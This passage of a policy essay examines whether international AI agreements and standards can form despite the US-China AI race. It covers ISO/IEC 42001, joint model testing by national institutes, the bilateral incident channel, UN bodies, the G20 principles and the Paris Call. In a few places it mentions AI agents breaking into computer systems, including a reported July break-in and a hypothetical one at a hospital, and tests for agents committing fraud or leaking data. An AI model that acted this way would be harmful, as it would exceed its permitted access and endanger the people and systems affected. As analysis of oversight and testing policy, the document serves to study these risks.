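Events other than disasters also prompted agreement. Losing an invitation persuaded the US Senate, and the risk of losing Intel's chips helped persuade China. After Verizon's decision in 2007, other CDMA operators knew that their largest ally was leaving. In each case, staying outside the common standard suddenly became a bigger disadvantage. The Franco-Soviet announcement of 1965 had the opposite effect, because it gave SECAM enough support to survive without a common standard.

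Something similar could happen in AI if the European Union, India and Japan all accepted the same safety test, which would put pressure on the United States and China to accept it too. That pressure would be much weaker if either the United States or China had already signed up enough countries to support a separate test, as France did for its SECAM television standard.

An AI accident might lead to international standards, as the sinking of the Titanic did for radio, but only if its cause were as easy to understand. Everyone could see that a nearby ship had missed the Titanic's distress call and that a second radio operator on that ship would have helped. After a large cyberattack, investigators might argue for months about whether an AI system had acted alone. A common format for recording what AI agents do would shorten that argument, but companies would have to adopt it before the attack.

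## What has been agreed while the AI race runs

The AI race sped up in 2025 and 2026, so those years test the prediction's assumption that competitive pressure prevents cooperation. Governments still signed many texts in that period, including some signed by both the United States and China. But most of these texts require little of their signatories, and several have yet to produce anything.

### Technical standards

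SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, has published more than 30 documents since its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. They define common terms, explain how to assess an AI system's effects on people and set requirements for auditors. The United States and China both remained members while their governments fought over chips.

The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages the AI systems it makes or uses. The organisation must decide who is responsible for them, assess their risks, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can certify that it does these things. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business both hold certificates. China adopted the text as a recommended national standard in 2024, so Chinese and American companies can already work from the same document.

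However, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company is run, not how its models behave. If one company's model refused 90 percent of requests for help with hacking and another's refused 10 percent, both companies could still be certified, because the standard sets no minimum score. Neither the US nor the Chinese government requires companies to use it, so it also doesn't meet the threshold for "dominant".

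In December 2025 ISO, IEC and ITU held a summit on AI standards in Seoul. The three organisations promised to pay more attention to human rights and to AI's effects on society, to bring more people into their work, and to help countries that lack expertise. Their statement placed no duties on governments.

Europe's experience suggests that the race is only one of the obstacles to agreeing on standards. The European Commission wanted CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk AI by up to 16 months, partly because companies would have had no standards to follow. The quality-management standard, EN 18286, arrived only in July 2026. The European committee could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as it stood, because the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights,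 while the international standard lets each organisation set its own objectives. Friendly countries that share a law have taken this long, so easing the race between the United States and China would not make agreement on standards quick.

### Joint tests by national institutes

Governments have also begun to test models together. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, eleven governments agreed that their new AI institutes would share information and research, according to The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network*. The group included the United States, Britain and Canada, but not China. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

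In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the same Meta model. They measured its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a text. Later exercises covered more languages and tested whether AI agents would commit fraud, leak sensitive information or carry out hacking tasks. The institutes wanted to improve their methods, not to pass or fail a product. If two institutes score the same model differently, they can check whether the translation, the number of attempts or the marking caused the difference.

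The network has led to smaller agreements. Australia and Canada, which led its work on AI-generated content, have since agreed to exchange testing methods and do joint research, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia and Canada agree strengthen cooperation AI safety*.

The network's testing exercises, which have already taken place, are the closest thing to a common testing standard for frontier AI. But no member has to accept another's results, and China, the only country close to the United States at the frontier, is not a member. The network therefore confirms what most people already believed, that allies can cooperate on tests during a race.

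### The incident channel

The most important agreement between the US and China is the "incident line". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to it and to a regular dialogue on 20 September 2026, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Bessent said the two sides would then discuss which AI dangers mattered most, such as uncontrollable agents or hackers who do not work for any government.

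Trump and Xi confirmed the plan in Washington later that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which covers the subject in three sentences. The two countries set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, scheduled the next exchange, and "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI [super intelligence] incidents". According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Chinese government's text is almost identical but refers to AI throughout, even though the White House had said that the leaders agreed to use Trump's term.

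The near-identical wording is good evidence that both governments accepted the plan to establish a channel, but by early December neither had announced that it was open. InfoCom noted in September that the White House had given no starting date and had not explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. In November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported before the Shenzhen meeting that the leaders would try to bring the idea closer to completion.

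A phone line is easy to install, but the governments also need information to share over it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, the critic of export controls, says each country would first need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and they would need technical staff to handle the warnings.

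If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital, Washington would need to hear from the company before it could reassure Beijing that the break-in was not an attack. The state laws that IFP examined would not have required OpenAI to disclose its July break-in, so Washington can't yet count on getting such reports. The channel is also better suited to accidents than to deliberate attacks, because a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to report it.

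The summit's military agreement was also a promise of a future document. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

### Test methods and military decisions

Bessent expected the two governments to exchange testing methods, which would have been the first practical step towards a testing standard that included both rivals. Neither government has announced since the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November that the exchange took place. Officials may have discussed methods privately, but they have published no list of tests, no schedule and no names of participating laboratories.

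The meeting's main reported result on AI was the understanding that humans should stay involved in major military actions, which Bessent described in an interview summarised by Rediff (2026). The Chinese account is less specific. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) cites the official news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Accepting that statement would not commit a Chinese official to any particular rule for drones or missiles.

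In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had already affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The later understanding is broader because it covers all major military actions, but it is known only from one official's description, and nobody has defined "major" or "involved". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets chosen by an AI system is in some sense involved. This is the only limit on AI use that the two countries' leaders are reported to have agreed on during 2026, and it doesn't restrict what models either country can build.

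### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and publish a yearly summary of research on AI's risks and benefits. The Dialogue brings governments together to discuss policy, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can write standards or inspect companies, and the panel does not cover military AI.

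The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2. China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel still includes both American and Chinese scientists. Chatham House counts disagreement over evidence among the main barriers to AI governance, so the panel could be useful if it gave governments a common account of the evidence.

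Some governments want the UN to do much more. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders backed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and Kazakhstan. They called for compulsory tests before companies release frontier models and for common standards between countries. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds.

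This is close to what the prediction describes, and its supporters acted without waiting for the race to slow. But the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and the supporters have only asked to explore an institution. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Trump told the General Assembly the same week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

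### The G20 principles

The broadest agreement of 2026 came from the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, whose ministers met in North Carolina at the start of September. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) describes how the American hosts went into the meeting wanting to persuade other countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

The US has largely succeeded in winning G20 support for light-touch AI rules. According to Eastland, in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, all the participating countries, including China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, under which governments should regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new AI regulators and consider what people lose when a useful product is delayed. The principles are not binding, and the G20's leaders will consider them at their summit in Florida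 later in December.

The ministers' broader statement also covers standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) lists "AI for standards and standards for AI" among its six subjects, and MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* reports that members supported open and transparent standards development. American opposition to new institutions therefore doesn't extend to existing ones. A country could follow the principles and still have its medical regulator require an ISO test for software that reads X-rays. Relying on sector regulators works less well for frontier models, because a general-purpose model that can help a hacker doesn't belong to any single sector.

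The G20's unanimity is weak evidence of common rules. Australia, Canada, Germany, Turkey and the European Union all belong to the G20. Less than three weeks after its ministers advised against new AI regulators, the leaders of those four countries and the president of the European Commission were asking the UN to consider a new institution. The two texts favour opposite approaches, but they concern different levels of government, so a country can support both, and doing so is easy when neither text obliges it to act.

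### The Paris Call

The most detailed promises on testing came from Paris, where President Macron had already tried to bring governments together on AI at a summit in February 2025. The summit's final statement called for open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy AI. PressAfrik's *Sommet de Paris* reports that 61 countries, including China, initially signed it, but that the United States and Britain refused. The statement, reproduced in the Canadian Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dealt mostly with access, jobs, energy use and development.

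By June 2026 AI companies were asking for common tests. At the G7 summit in Évian, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international forum to establish "globally accepted standards for testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis proposed an American-led coalition, The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports. The meeting produced no binding commitments, and a dispute among allies overshadowed it. The US government had just barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, a decision Macron called "strictly nationalist".

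Macron's next attempt was the Paris Call for AI safety and security, of 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) sets out its main commitments:

- **Common evaluations.** Governments, developers and researchers will build a shared framework for testing models, using the work of the AI institutes' network. It will cover hacking, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control.
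- **Published results.** The signers will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public database.
- **Incident reports.** They will improve early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents.
- **Duties for developers.** Companies will disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders test them and have a way to shut them down.

If the signers did all this, customers and regulators could compare models from several countries on the same terms, which is the purpose of a testing standard. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) gives the Canadian prime minister's list of signers: six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) and four civil society groups. No Chinese company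 is on the list. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign either.

Bessent, Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and Britain's prime minister took part in the meeting. Some reports also name Japan as a signer, but the Canadian list does not. Libnanews (2026) reports that Takaichi supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but said countries could choose different ways of supervising models. Britain hopes to advance international standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

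The French announcement included no timetable and no penalty for breaking the promises. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau agrees with what the text says but expects it to fail unless regulators follow it up. A month after the signing, it is too early to blame anyone for the missing database, but its appearance would be a better sign of progress than more signatures.

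The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy has more legal force, because it will bind the countries that ratify it, but it covers testing in less detail. Canada signed in February 2025, joining 11 other countries and the European Union, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The United States had signed under President Biden, but China has not signed. The convention sets out general duties, exempts national security and leaves each government to decide how to apply it to private companies.

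### The American companies' deadlines

The White House has started adding deadlines to the accord it signed with technology companies in September. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a White House statement on a 3 December meeting with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. The companies promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also publish a plan for technical controls that stop models from entering computer systems unexpectedly.

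These are the firmest deadlines in any of the 2026 texts, but they apply only to American companies and do not depend on any other country. The companies could also meet the "minimum internal standards" with six different documents, since the statement does not require a common one. If they wrote a common version, NIST could later propose it to ISO, where Chinese members could comment and vote. American companies would already be using the method, which is the kind of first-mover advantage that Krasner describes.

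### How far the race explains the record

| Agreement | United States and China | What it requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | Both belong to the committee that wrote it | Nothing, unless a company or government chooses to use it | In use |
| Joint tests, since 2024 | Only the United States takes part | Institutes share methods | Several exercises finished |
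| UN panel and Dialogue, 2025 | China in favour, the United States against the panel's membership | Experts report and governments talk | Panel appointed |
| G20 ministers' principles, September 2026 | Both | Nothing binding | Leaders still to consider them |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Both | The two governments set up a line for warnings | No announced opening |
| Human control of major military actions, November 2026 | Both, according to Bessent | Humans stay involved | No published text or checks |
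| Paris Call, November 2026 | Neither government | Common tests and public results | No timetable |
| US companies' deadlines, December 2026 | American companies only | Auditors and internal controls | First deadline on 31 December |

A race does not prevent every agreement between the rivals, but it may still prevent those that require major concessions. Nothing in the table requires either government to accept a test it did not choose, open a data centre to inspectors or give up a model. That fits the game theory, in which limits need more trust and checking than standards do.

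The Trump administration's behaviour is hard to reconcile with the prediction. In February 2025 it refused to sign a general statement about inclusive AI. By September 2026 models were far more capable and the race was at least as intense, yet the administration agreed with China on a channel and a dialogue. People who expect shared danger to bring agreement would attribute this change to that summer's incidents. Better trade relations could also explain it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders had extended their trade truce and agreed on tariff cuts.

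Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a third explanation, which supports the lead-first view. He told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve talks with China. But Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He added that the September results may be near the most the relationship allows at present.

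The companies' promises are better evidence for the prediction. At Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not reduce to a tolerable level. Ten companies, none of them Chinese, have joined the Paris Call, which contains no such promise. The race sped up between the two events, so the weaker result fits the prediction. But American politics changed as well. The Biden administration helped to found the institutes' network and signed the Council of Europe's convention while tightening chip controls on China. Its successor distrusts international regulation on principle, and a slower race might not change that.

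### Shared priorities on paper

Two research projects suggest that cooperation is already more advanced than the rivalry makes it look. Both compare large collections of policy documents.

The Bennett School studied 1,041 documents covering a decade of work by international bodies. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turobov (2026) reports that the bodies' shared priorities include accountability for algorithmic decisions, data protection and help for workers. Turobov calls their different methods functionally equivalent. For transparency, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC stresses that human officials should approve a system before anyone uses it, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union asks for explanations that make sense in local cultures.

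Turobov thinks this kind of agreement will last longer than a negotiated treaty, because it comes from shared problems and does not depend on diplomats staying on good terms. The argument is reasonable for goals, since a change of government rarely makes data protection unpopular, but it is weaker for rules. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans might need an official to approve the software under one system and need to send each applicant a notice under another. To operate under both, it would have to do both, even though the two rules serve the same purpose, and a common standard would remove that duplication.

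The argument also requires the bodies to be more independent of one another than they are. Many countries belong to several of them, and Turobov himself notes that the OECD's 2019 principles became a baseline for the G20. When many governments must approve a document, they tend to keep only what everyone accepts, so such documents will look alike even if the governments disagree about a great deal. The article does not explain how the team measured agreement, so it is hard to tell how much of the similarity goes beyond general language.

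A team led by J.P. Singh of George Mason University instead studied national strategies from more than 70 countries. The team used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together and treats each group as a topic. A strategy might be 50 percent about research, 30 percent about skills and 20 percent about privacy. Countries whose strategies have similar mixtures form a cluster.

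Singh (2026), in *Global cooperation on AI governance under way*, finds one cluster of European Union countries, which try to balance competitiveness with ethical and social concerns, and another of Latin American countries, which build on their existing digital infrastructure. Spain appears in both. The World Bank's documents resemble those of many developing countries. Singh concludes from these patterns that governments are learning from one another and that something like global cooperation is already taking place.

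Topic modelling shows what governments write about but reveals much less about what they want. It could place a strategy in favour of compulsory safety tests close to one against them, because both use the same words. Countries can also copy each other without agreeing on anything. If Chile borrowed a paragraph from Spain's strategy, neither country would have to change its rules when the other did.

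Singh's results on the two leading powers, the United States and China, are the most relevant to the prediction, and they count against an optimistic view. The two did not cluster with any other country. Singh describes both strategies as concerned mainly with global dominance, research and scientific expertise. He accepts that formal links involving either country remain hard to create, but expects the rest of the world to form them much more easily.
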